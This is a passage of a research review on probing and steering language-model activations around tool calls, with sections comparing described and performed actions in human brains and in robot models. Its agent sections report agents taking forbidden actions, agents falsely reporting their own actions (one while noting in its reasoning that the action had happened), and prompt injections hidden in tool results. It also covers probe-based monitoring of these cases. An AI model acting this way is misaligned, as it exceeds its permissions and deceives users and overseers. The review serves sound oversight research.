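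However, their way of measuring "knowing" makes this result likely. They trained the need probe on the correct labels, so it learns to predict need correctly whether or not the model makes any such judgement. On arithmetic, it could do fairly well by detecting long expressions. The more accurate the probe is, the more of the mismatch counts as a failure to act.

The angle is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each activation in Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 numbers, but the probes had at most 2,800 training examples, so even two probes for the same thing can come out perpendicular. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) trained two probes to forecast the same behaviour from different parts of their data, and the cosine between them was −0.02. The partial alignment in the middle layers suggests that noise doesn't fully explain the angle in Qwen. But going by the published counts,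 needing a calculator and calling one correlate at only about 0.22 in Qwen3-8B. We should therefore expect the two directions to differ, and the angle may add no evidence beyond that mismatch.

Steering provides better evidence about the call direction. Adding or subtracting it corrected 94–100% of the originally wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66–99% on factual questions. The researchers didn't steer along the need direction because, they argued, no output directly shows what a model judges. But they could have added the need direction and checked whether the model called the tool more often, which would test whether the information about need affects the decision.

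Using the need probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when it predicted "necessary" and blocking one otherwise, reduced mismatches on new arithmetic problems from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. Simply removing the calculator would have reduced Qwen's mismatches to about 14% but raised Llama's to about 41%. So for Llama, the probe was picking up useful information that the model's own decision didn't reflect.

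Asking the models directly recovered little of this information. When they had to say whether they needed a tool before answering arithmetic problems, their judgements correlated with actual need at only 0.07–0.23. Being asked also changed their decisions about using the tool. Qwen3-8B changed its decision about whether to use the calculator on 49% of the problems, and its decisions then contradicted its stated judgement only 2% of the time. As with a written plan, the model can follow a judgement once it is in the text, whether or not it had made that judgement before being asked.

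### Decisions before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models decide to call a tool before they write out their reasoning. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B requests and lists of tools, some of which were unsuitable, and trained linear probes on the activations just before the first word of reasoning. They tested each model on two benchmarks. The probes predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four cases and above 0.90 in the other.

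Predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were nearly perfect by the end. The prediction before the reasoning agreed with the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

This doesn't necessarily mean the model had already decided. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the model will probably not call it, and a probe could detect the mismatch between request and tool before the model decides. A classifier that reads only the request and the tools would be a useful baseline.

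The researchers also built a steering vector by taking the average activation for requests where the model made a call and subtracting the average for requests where it didn't. They added the vector to induce a call or subtracted it to suppress one. The table shows how often this changed the model's decision at the highest steering strength. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
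|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7–79%, but the lowest figure here is 11%. A direction for an unrelated true-or-false judgement changed no decisions, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they also applied it throughout the reasoning and the answer, so the experiment can't show that an early decision caused the later call. Steering worked less well when Qwen didn't reason, changing 18–29% of decisions at the same strength. If the decision were complete before the reasoning, leaving the reasoning out should make little difference, so some of the effect probably builds up as the model writes. Steering only at the last token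 before the reasoning would separate that part from the effect of an early decision.

When steering changed a decision, the written reasoning usually supported the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was one for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen said it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that since this was the available function, the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

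Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original. They agreed on a category for 161 of the cases in which steering had induced a call. In 108 of these, the steered reasoning included an invented fact, default value or user wish, and in 48 it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. When steering suppressed a call, the reasoning more often showed hesitation or a change of direction. For example, Qwen decided against searching for a hair salon because the user hadn't named the state.

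The rate of invention is high partly because most of the example requests that lead to no call lack a suitable tool or a necessary detail, so it is hard to argue for a call without making something up. The results also show only that a model can produce a rationalisation when something other than its stated reasons pushes it towards a call, not that its ordinary reasoning is one. Even so, a model's written deliberation is an unreliable record of its decision.

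### Planned and executed moves

When a model plans several steps, it is about to perform only the next one, so that step can be compared with those it has only planned. Researchers did this with gpt-oss-20b in grid mazes, where the model saw the whole maze but chose one move at a time. They trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations.

| Correct predictions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
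|---|---|---|
| Next move | 40% | 54% |
| All of the next four moves | 13% | 9% |

Random guessing among four directions would get one move right 25% of the time and four moves in a row right 0.4% of the time, although paths often run straight, so a simple rule could beat 0.4%. After the reasoning, the activations contained more information about the immediate move and less about the moves after it. The accuracy of a separate probe that reconstructed the maze from the activations also fell from 75% to 60%. As the model gets closer to acting, it seems to keep the information it needs for the act and lose some of the rest.

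The activations contain roughly where the model and the goal are, however, so the transformer used as a probe might be working out a route from those positions rather than decoding a plan the model had made. Changing a decoded future move and checking whether the model later makes the new one would help to settle this.

The maze results also point to a different source of mistakes than the calculator results. Of the model's bad moves, 58% would have been good in the maze that the probe reconstructed. This suggests that the model often chooses moves that fit its mistaken picture of the maze, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that models made mistakes despite having the correct information. But the reconstruction usually leaves out walls, so a bad move can easily look good.

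### Wrong calls and forbidden calls

Just before a model makes a tool call, its activations show clearly that a call is coming, but less clearly whether it is the right one. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on the last-layer activations of three models as they carried out simulated office, banking and travel tasks. On new tasks without attacks, the probes distinguished wrong calls from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.62–0.70. When attackers tried to override the system's instructions, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B dropped to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Under the same attacks, the model's average uncertainty over the tokens of the call was a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.76.

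Uncertainty has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from the call itself, while the probe uses only the activation before the call. The probes also had just over 1,000 training examples across all three models. A better probe in an earlier layer might do well, but the results show that we can infer little from detecting that a model is about to act.

A call can also be technically correct but forbidden. Fayyazi and colleagues built pairs of simulated tasks that differ only in a fact that determines whether the agent may take a particular action, such as a message from the resource's owner. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-26B and gpt-oss-20b with tools that affected no real systems. After reading that the action wasn't allowed, the agents still took it in 2–13% of runs.

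Probes detected these violations accurately between the end of the agent's written reasoning and the start of the call. They distinguished violations from other actions with an AUROC of 0.985, and from authorised uses of the same action with an AUROC of 0.92. But a text classifier scored about 0.95 on the second comparison, and so did a language model that read the agent's reasoning. The probes had a small lead right after the agent read the deciding fact, when there was no new text to read, but they scored only 0.58. For most of the process, then, the probes found little in the activations that a careful reader couldn't have worked out from the text.

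Still, the probe seemed to track something more general than particular words, reaching 0.81 on kinds of violation absent from its training data. It also followed what the agent took to be true rather than what was true. In another benchmark, attackers hid instructions in tool results and signed them with the user's name. The agents that obeyed usually treated these as real requests, and the probe flagged only 7–9% of the resulting calls, at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary ones. So the same unauthorised act can have different activations depending on whether the agent has concluded that it is unauthorised.

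Fayyazi and colleagues also steered the agent when the probe fired. In Gemma-4, steering a single turn reduced violations at that turn from 41% to 6%, but 70% of the prevented violations happened anyway within the next six turns. Checking every action worked much better, reducing violations over the whole run from 68% to 15%. The violations probably returned after single-turn steering because the earlier text, which steering doesn't change, still made the forbidden action more likely. Any plan that an agent has already written down may have a similar effect.

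### What the agent says it did

The false reports described earlier are usually of actions that never happened, but the agents in *The Agent Knew* often described an action they had performed as one they hadn't. Some asked for permission to do what they had already done and, if the answer was no, reported that they had been unable to go ahead.

Across three models, 70% of reports were false after a late request like this, compared with 8% after other violations. This gap exaggerates the effect of the request, because Muse made many of the late requests and gave false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it made one. Within the same model and type of task, false reports were 2.8 times as common after a late request.

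The researchers then went back to the point just before the report and varied only the final message to the agent. A neutral message asked for a report. A second message also reminded the agent to check the report against the actions it had executed, which increased false reports. A third included a log of every call that had changed something and its result. After late requests for permission, the log reduced false reports only from 80% to 71%.

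The agents therefore had information about what they had done, but their false reports were not necessarily all deliberate. In one run, Muse acknowledged in its reasoning that it had acted without permission. After the refusal, it wrote there that it couldn't take the action, as if it hadn't already done so. It may have let the most recent message override the earlier record. Another run was much closer to a lie, because Muse noted in its reasoning just before the report that the action had already happened, and still reported that it couldn't be completed.

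One message required the agent to list evidence for each claim and state any limitations. This reduced Muse's false reports from 80% to 31% but raised gpt-oss's from 16% to 42%. In one example, gpt-oss had left out that it had used somebody else's credentials. When required to state limitations, it falsely claimed that no step had broken any policy.

A probe predicted false reports before the agent began to write them, with an AUROC of 0.745 on new runs. Most deception probes tested in conversation instead read the lie itself or a follow-up question. A text classifier generally did better than this probe. The probe's advantage was clearest when researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning. It then scored 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the text classifier and 0.65 for a language model reading the reasoning.

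The direction that predicted false reports didn't control them, since steering Muse along it either had no effect or made them more common. The researchers found a more useful direction by sampling several reports from the same point in a run and subtracting the average activation for false reports from the average for honest ones. This keeps the task and everything before the report constant. Steering along this direction reduced false reports after late requests from 71% to 44%, while a random direction barely changed them. It worked about as well when applied only to the reasoning before the report, which suggests that the agent largely decides what to say during that reasoning. But it didn't help with other kinds of false report, so it isn't a general direction for describing one's own actions honestly.

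Fayyazi and colleagues also looked for false statements that come *before* an action. In published transcripts of airline agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three OpenAI models falsely told customers that a change was permitted before making 26% of 227 forbidden changes. They made no such false statements before the 667 permitted changes, which isn't surprising, since a permitted change rarely needs a false justification. Some of the false statements don't look like lies. Claude told one customer that a booking made on 12 May was "within the last 24 hours" of 15 May, giving both dates, which could be bad arithmetic.

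### The same words with and without a deletion

None of these experiments keeps the wording of a call the same while changing whether it runs. The authorised and unauthorised pairs come closest, but the agent performs the action in both. A direct test could change one sentence in the system prompt to tell the model either that software will run its calls or that software will print them as examples in a manual. The model would write the same call in both conditions.

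| | Calls appear in a manual | Calls run |
|---|---|---|
| Read `notes.txt` | Described read | Performed read |
| Delete `notes.txt` | Described deletion | Performed deletion |

Researchers would record the activation at the file name inside the call, before any result comes back, and calculate

$$v = (h_{\text{delete, run}} - h_{\text{read, run}}) - (h_{\text{delete, manual}} - h_{\text{read, manual}})$$

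In the two-by-two design, this is $v$, the additional shift when the model carries out a deletion. The researchers should again estimate it twice, from separate sets of files, to check that it isn't noise.

When a model claims to have made a tool call that it never made, there is no call to record, so the matched wording has to come from the model's report. Suppose that in every conversation the user pastes in a log of another agent deleting one file, and the model then deletes a different file.

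| Report | Model deleted `notes.txt`, other agent deleted `tasks.txt` | Model deleted `tasks.txt`, other agent deleted `notes.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| "I deleted notes.txt." | True | False |
| "I deleted tasks.txt." | False | True |

Both files are gone in every case, and each conversation contains a deletion call and a success message for each file. A probe can identify the false reports only by combining the sentence with information about who made which call. To add a described case, the user could ask for a story in which an agent says the same sentence. Models might seldom write the false reports unprompted. If researchers prefill those, they should prefill the true reports too, so that both kinds have the same author.

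A second model reading the finished transcripts would again provide a baseline. Researchers could then use steering to test whether the model uses $v$, by adding $v$ while the model writes a deletion call in the manual and afterwards asking whether `notes.txt` still exists. If adding $v$ makes the model answer that the file is gone, and adding random directions doesn't, then $v$ helps the model distinguish a deletion it has carried out from one it has only written down.

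## Action words in human brains and in text-only models

People can read the word "kick", imagine a kick, watch one and perform one, and neuroscientists have compared brain activity in most of these conditions. Their results illustrate how describing and performing an action can partly overlap. They have argued for more than twenty years about what the overlap means, and many of their arguments also apply to language models.

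### Watching and doing

In the 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues in Parma recorded from single neurons in macaques' premotor cortex, a region that helps plan movements. Some neurons fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it saw somebody else grasp it. These *mirror neurons* inspired the theory that we understand an action by partly simulating it in our own motor system. Applied to language, this theory of *embodied simulation* predicts that reading "kick" will involve some of the brain activity needed for kicking.

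Gregory Hickok, a prominent critic, argued that mirror neurons may not contribute to understanding. They might fire at the sight of a grasp because of a learned association that helps the monkey choose its own next movement. He also pointed out that some people with brain damage can't perform an action properly but still recognise it. Finding information about an action in these neurons doesn't show that the brain uses it for understanding, and the same limit applies to a probe that transfers in a language model.

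A neuron that fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches one may not carry the same information in the two conditions. In *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor mirror neurons*, Pomper and colleagues (2023) had monkeys watch and perform three ways of manipulating an object. They tested whether the code that distinguished the three actions in one condition also worked in the other. At most moments it didn't, although about a fifth of the neurons had periods with a shared code.

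Brain scans show broad overlap in activity when people perform, imitate, imagine or observe actions, but the overlap extends beyond the regions that mirror neuron theory predicts. *ALE meta-analysis of action observation and imitation in the human brain* combines 139 studies and finds activity in the classic mirror areas, but also in visual areas and other parts of the cortex. *The neural correlates of actions* combines 416 experiments on six kinds of task. It finds that execution, imitation and imagery converged on one part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, but does not include observation, the task that matters most to the theory, in that convergence.

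### Reading "kick"

The best-known comparison of described and performed movements is *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex* (Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller, 2004). Fourteen English speakers lay in a scanner and silently read 150 words, 50 each for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". They also moved their tongues, index fingers and feet. The researchers matched the three groups of words for length, frequency and how easy they are to imagine, and didn't tell the participants what the experiment was about.

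The motor cortex contains a rough map of the body, with the feet near the top of the brain and the face lower on the side. Activity for action words matched this map. Activity for arm words partly overlapped with activity for finger movements, and activity for leg words with activity for foot movements. Face words activated an area next to the one for tongue movements, without overlapping it. This may be because words such as "bite" and "chew" involve the jaw more than the tongue. Eight people rated the words on a seven-point scale, and face words scored 3.0 for involving the tongue, whereas arm words scored 5.2 for the hands and leg words 5.1 for the feet.

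*Brain mechanisms linking language and action* (Pulvermüller, 2005) proposes that networks of neurons for words and actions interact. People often hear or use "kick" when somebody is kicking. Because neurons that frequently fire together become more strongly connected, the paper suggests that the network for the word comes to include part of the motor cortex. A text-only model can learn that "kick" often appears near "ball" and "leg", but its training never pairs the word with an actual kick.

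One strength of the experiment is that it compares body parts with one another, which removes whatever is common to all reading or to all movement, much as the honest statements do in the two-by-two design for lying. But the overlap may be less precise than it looks. The researchers blurred the scans with a 12 mm filter and combined the participants' results, which can make neighbouring areas seem to overlap. They also picked out regions that responded to one group of words, then used the same scans to show that those regions responded most to that group. This exaggerates the differences between groups, because some of the noise that got a region selected is also counted as evidence for it.

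Later results are mixed. *Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing* reports that when people listened to sentences about mouth, hand and leg actions, Tettamanti and colleagues found activity in the premotor cortex but not in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands more directly to the muscles. *Action/Verb processing* describes findings that hand and leg representations overlap, contrary to the theory. *At the Mercy of Strategies* reports that a left sensorimotor area responded to simple verbs for movements but not to longer verbs that merely contain one, as "comprehend" contains an old word for grasping. This result favours a link to meaning, because a reaction to the letters alone would not have distinguished the two kinds of verb.

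Brain scans average over many neurons, so they can't show whether the same cells respond to a word and an action. In *A shared neural substrate for action verbs and observed actions in human posterior parietal cortex*, Aflalo and colleagues (2020) recorded from single neurons as people with paralysis read action verbs and watched videos of the same actions filmed from several angles. Some neurons that distinguished between the videos also distinguished between the verbs. This is stronger evidence of a shared code than overlapping areas of activity on a scan, but the participants only read about the actions or watched someone else perform them, and didn't perform them themselves.

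### A cause or a by-product of understanding?

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza made the most influential objection to the embodied interpretation. They suggested that readers may understand "kick" first, which then causes activity to spread to the motor cortex. They compared this to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell but didn't need saliva to recognise the sound.

*Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions* suggests that the activity helps readers model situations rather than understand words. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, develop a similar idea with a sentence about a man who transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another. A reader can follow the sentence without deciding whether he scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together. Casto and colleagues propose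 that the brain's language areas produce a fairly shallow interpretation and sometimes pass it on to other systems that fill in the movements, objects and people. If so, the motor cortex should be active for some readers and tasks but not others, which would explain part of the inconsistency.

The brain's language areas seem to respond equally strongly whether or not a sentence makes sense. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" activates them as much as a sentence about walking a dog in the park does. People with severe damage to these areas can still have intact knowledge of the world.

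Bedny and colleagues (2008) questioned the link to sensory experience more directly in *Concepts Are More than Percepts*. They found that brain areas near those for seeing motion responded more to verbs than to nouns, regardless of how much motion the words implied. A later study found the same kind of response in people who had been blind from birth. This is evidence against the idea that the response replays movements people have seen, although blind people can still draw on their own movements.

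One of the best-known behavioural effects has also failed to replicate. People had seemed to respond faster with a movement towards the body when a sentence described something coming towards them. Kaschak, one of the two researchers who first reported this effect, helped repeat a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2022). None found a reliable effect, and the average was essentially zero.

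Some of the evidence is positive, since damage to the motor cortex can impair the processing of action words. But in *Movement priming of EEG/MEG brain responses for action-words*, Mollo, Pulvermüller and Hauk (2016) acknowledge that there is much more evidence for a link from language to action than from action to language. Pulvermüller and Hauk were two of the three researchers behind the original "kick" experiment.

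Experiments on language models have a similar imbalance. Steering Claude with emotion vectors from stories showed that content learned from descriptions can affect what it does. To test the opposite link, researchers could take a direction from a model's own deletion calls, remove it while the model reads a story about a deleted file, and ask the model whether the file still exists. If the model understood the story just as well, its representation of performing a deletion wouldn't be necessary for understanding a description of one, even if a probe trained on one also worked on the other.

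### Imagining a movement

The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod described imagined movements as "in fact actions, except for the fact that they are not executed". According to his *motor simulation theory*, imagining a kick involves planning it as usual without moving the muscles. *Neural Correlates of Motor Imagery, Action Observation, and Movement Execution* (Hardwick, Caspers and colleagues, 2018) used earlier scanning studies to compare the brain networks for all three conditions. Imagined and executed movements both activated premotor and parietal areas, but most of the brain volume involved was active for only one of the two. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and control, was consistently active only during imagery.

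*Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) uses the same studies of imagined and executed movement and adds a third group on working memory, which is the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind. A voxel is a small cube of brain tissue, here 2 mm wide.

| Task | Papers | Size of network (voxels) | Share of imagery network also active |
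|---|---|---|---|
| Executing a movement | 71 | 11,229 | 28% |
| Imagining a movement | 134 | 16,194 | – |
| Working memory | 492 | 27,724 | 60% |

Imagining a movement seems to have more in common with remembering a list than with moving, but mostly because the networks differ in size. The execution network is so small that it could cover at most 69% of the imagery network, while the working-memory network could cover all of it. The working-memory network is probably larger partly because it is based on many more studies. After Van Caenegem and colleagues adjusted the networks to similar sizes, the shares were 32% for execution and 36% for working memory. It is safer to conclude that imagery overlaps with both to about the same extent.

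Experiments that interfere with working memory give better evidence of its role in imagining movement. Doing mental arithmetic at the same time made people slower to imagine a movement but not to perform it. Magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex had the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while it was thinking about something else, so an imagined act may compete with other silent work in both people and the model.

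How do people imagine a movement without making it? Van Caenegem and colleagues describe recordings from the primary motor cortex during real and imagined wrist movements. The activity occupied three perpendicular subspaces: one active in both conditions, one only during real movements, and one only during imagined ones. The activity specific to imagery changed over time in much the same way as activity during a real movement, but along directions that don't lead to muscle commands. Neuroscientists call such directions *output-null*. If $r$ is the activity of the neurons and the matrix $W$ converts it into muscle commands $m$, then

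$$m = Wr, \qquad W r_{\text{null}} = 0$$

Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' activity. If both increase by 5, the muscle contracts. If one increases by 5 and the other decreases by 5, the muscle doesn't move, though each neuron has changed by as much as before.

A probe trained on real wrist movements would miss the activity specific to imagined ones, while CKA could still show a close resemblance between the two in the same recordings.

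### A model has no muscles to hold still

A text-only language model has no muscles, no sense of limb position and no sensation of movement. It also always produces an output, because each pass through its layers ends in a probability for every token. When Claude copied a sentence while thinking about aquariums, it had no movement to suppress and only had to score the sentence's next word higher than "aquariums".

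Models do have something like output-null directions. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities as they were, so a change $x$ to the final activation has no effect on the next token if

$$W_U x = c\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $c$ is any number and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. (This leaves out a normalisation step.) Researchers could check whether imagined content moves towards such directions in the last few "motor" layers, or whether it simply fades, as the signal for "aquariums" seemed to in newer Claude models. Fading would be a less interesting similarity to the brain, because the imagined wrist movements kept their structure.

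Even a perfect match between brains and models would explain only how a model suppresses a word. A person has to send commands to the leg to kick, but a model's final layers don't distinguish deleting a file from writing about deleting it.

Movement also differs from text in the feedback it produces. According to *Let's do it*, the brain starts from an intended result and selects motor commands that should achieve it. It uses an internal copy of these commands, called an *efference copy*, to predict what will happen, so it can correct some errors before they occur. It then compares what the senses detect with both the prediction and the intended result.

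Each token a language model outputs becomes part of its next input. This returned token resembles an efference copy, the brain's internal copy of a motor command, more than it resembles sensory feedback, because it records what the model produced and not the consequences. Someone who reaches for a cup may knock it over, so the result can differ from the command. The returned token is always the one the program sampled, so it can be unexpected only if the model gave it a low probability.

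For an agent, tool results are closer to sensory feedback, but they usually arrive only after the call has finished. A person, by contrast, can adjust a reach while the arm is moving.

Researchers could test whether models also predict the results of their calls, as people do with an efference copy. They could train a probe on messages confirming or denying that a file is gone, then apply it at the end of a deletion call, before any result comes back. If the model is predicting the result, the probe's output should change when earlier context shows that the file is protected. As a control, they could apply the probe to another agent's call in a pasted log. If it worked equally well there, the model would be predicting what happens to files, not specifically the results of its own actions.

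### Asking a model what a body feels

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much models know about bodily experience. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate words on the same scales that people had used in two earlier surveys. In the first, 829 people rated 5,553 words on seven scales, covering properties such as pleasantness, size and concreteness. In the second, 3,500 people used eleven scales to rate how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses and through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, torso and head. The researchers used the second survey's ratings for 4,442 of the same words.

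At first the models refused to rate bodily experience because they had no body. Xu and colleagues therefore changed the question from how much "you" experience something to how much human beings do. This is a reasonable solution, but the resulting ratings describe human experience and don't show what happens inside a model when it processes "kick".

The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of individual people. A model passed on a scale if its ratings were not detectably less similar to one person's ratings than another person's were.

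| Type of scale | GPT-4 | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to senses or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The title's conclusion fits the three weaker models well, but it is too strong for GPT-4. On the movement scales, GPT-4's average similarity to a person was at most 0.36 standard deviations below the similarity between two people, and for hand and arm actions it was higher than the similarity between two people. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. For a related question about grasping from another survey, the correlation was 0.88. These results make it hard to call GPT-4's knowledge of what people do with their hands poor.

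GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse when Xu and colleagues considered the movement scales together. For each pair of words, they calculated how far apart the ratings were,

$$d_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $x_i$ contains all the ratings of word $i$ in one group of scales. They then correlated a model's distances with a person's. The two ChatGPT models' correlations were about 0.21 lower for movement than for the scales unrelated to the body, but only about 0.02 lower for the senses. PaLM and Gemini showed a different pattern, with large drops of similar size for both. So the finding that movement is the hardest of all rests mainly on the ChatGPT models.

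One possible explanation is that movement depends more on having a body. Another is that people write less about it. Most people who write that they picked up a cup don't mention what their elbow did, so a text-only model has few descriptions of such movements to learn from.

### Did seeing pictures help?

GPT-4 and Gemini trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues checked whether the newer models had improved most on scales related to vision. In human ratings, the correlation with the visual scale was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and 0.02 for actions of the torso. These correlations explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of Gemini's over PaLM. At the slope found for the ChatGPT models, the scale for ease of imagining should gain more than the torso scale, by about as much as a correlation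 that rises from 0.50 to 0.84.

However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to images, and Xu and colleagues recognise that they can't isolate the cause. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. They take this as support for their main conclusion, but it weakens the case that GPT-4 needed images to do as well as it did.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of visual experience had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, even though the model accepts images. This is another reason to doubt that training on images reliably produces better visual ratings.

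Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of English words. The model's correlation with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on a test of how it arranged words by bodily experience, similar to the comparison of distances above. The same model also improved on Dutch words, from 0.13 to 0.64. A version trained on Dutch sensory ratings improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35, although its training included no ratings of movement.

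The simplest explanation is that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge and learned to turn it into ratings, since fine-tuning didn't give it a body and a list of numbers contains little information about what kicking feels like. The transfer from senses to movement needs some caution to interpret, because the two are related in people. We often handle the things we feel with our hands, so better ratings of touch could improve the ratings of hand actions.

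Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less, so what the model learned depended heavily on the training format. A model that gives bad ratings may still have the information. Both studies score what models write, and a probe on the activations for "kick" could find information that the written rating doesn't reflect.

### What would count as grounding?

Stevan Harnad has argued since 1990 that words can't get their meaning only from other words. Someone who looks up an unknown word in a dictionary finds more words, and if all of those are unknown too, the search never ends. At least some words must connect directly to things the person can see, touch and act on. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) discusses this *symbol grounding problem* with ChatGPT and concludes that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, because it lacks this direct connection. In his view,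 a machine that matched people in conversation would still fall short of one that could also do what people do with the objects they talk about.

Harnad accepts that text alone takes a model much further than he expected. He suggests that language at this scale has built-in regularities that partly make up for the missing connection, such as a resemblance between the structure of what people say and the structure of what they describe. So he and his opponents agree that text carries much of the structure of action, but they disagree about whether a model that has learned that structure knows what the words mean.

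*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically disqualify language models as models of the mind. It proposes settling the question by looking for measurable differences between grounded and ungrounded systems. If both represent a concept in the same way, grounding can't matter much for explaining how people use it. The rating studies found such differences, but they shrank in a better model and after fine-tuning, which counts against the view that only a body could remove them. Harnad could reply that ratings don't test grounding because they are just more words.

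His argument is strongest for actions like kicking and weaker for actions like deleting a file. A text-only model has never moved a leg, and nothing it writes will move one. But a model with tools can change a file, and what it reads afterwards depends on whether the change worked. This connects the model directly to what the word "file" refers to, although the connection passes through text in both directions. Pretraining included no such connection, so if it matters, training a model as an agent should change how it represents the word "delete".

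To find out, researchers could adapt the experiment on "kick" and "pick". A model would read sentences about deleting, sending and copying, and separately make tool calls that perform each action. The calls would need meaningless names, such as `tool_17`, because a call containing the word "delete" would resemble a sentence about deletion simply by sharing the word. Hauk and colleagues didn't have this problem, because physical movements don't contain words. The researchers would then test whether a probe that separates the three kinds of sentence also separates the three kinds of call, and whether it does so better after the model has trained with tools than before.

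## Models trained to move robots or play games

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction such as "push the can to the lower right side of the table", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots. The resulting model can read the word "push" and also make a robot push things, so researchers could use it to repeat the comparison between reading "kick" and moving a foot.

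### From an instruction to a movement

Seven numbers can describe the next small movement of a typical robot arm: three for its change in position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. RT-2, a model from 2023, turns such numbers into tokens by dividing each number's range into bins. For example, if the arm can move up to 5 cm forwards or backwards in one step and there are 256 bins, a movement of 2 cm forwards falls into the 180th bin. The model predicts these *action tokens* the same way it predicts words, and software converts them back into numbers for the motors.

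Other models have a separate *action decoder*. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, study two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second network uses the resulting activations to generate a short stretch of movement. This second network learns by *flow matching*. During training, it receives a mixture of a demonstrated movement $x_1$ and random noise $x_0$,

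$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control a robot, it starts with fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it reaches a usable movement.

These two designs require different experiments. If a model outputs movements as action tokens, the same layers process both words and movements, so researchers can train a probe on one and test it on the other. A separate decoder has its own activations, and a direction that represents "push" in the vision-language model may not represent anything in the decoder. Researchers can still change the vision-language model's activations along that direction and see whether the robot moves differently.

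### The word "push" and the movement

The word and the movement can share a representation only if pushing differs from other movements in some consistent way. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, measured how much uncertainty about the verb in an instruction disappears once we know what happened:

$$I(\text{verb}; X) = H(\text{verb}) - H(\text{verb} \mid X)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, in bits, and $X$ is either the arm's movement or a pair of images from before and after the movement. The data were 27,271 recordings of a real arm under human control, with 17 different verbs in the instructions.

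The images were more informative overall, but the movement added about 0.06 bits beyond the images. Most of this came from "move" and "put", which can leave a scene looking much the same. For "fold", the movement added nothing, since the images already show a folded cloth. For "push", the movement was slightly more informative than the images, at 0.011 bits compared with 0.008. These numbers are small partly because each is one verb's share of the total and few recordings involve pushing. In a typical push, the gripper stays open most of the time and closes late or not at all.

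The verb was harder to identify from action tokens than from the original movement, whether the tokens came from RT-2's bins or from either of two methods that compress several steps of movement into fewer tokens. More compression generally made it harder. Developers choose these tokens to reproduce the arm's path accurately, but a tiny difference in the path may change which verb applies, while a large one may not.

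SALT is a set of tokens trained both to reproduce movements and to let a language model with fixed weights reconstruct the instruction. One SALT token stood for flips 98% of the time. Another covered turning, including recordings whose instruction, "lever vertical to front", doesn't contain the word "turn". A robot policy (the model that chooses the robot's movements) succeeded in 72% of simulated trials with SALT, compared with 43% with similar tokens trained only to reproduce movements.

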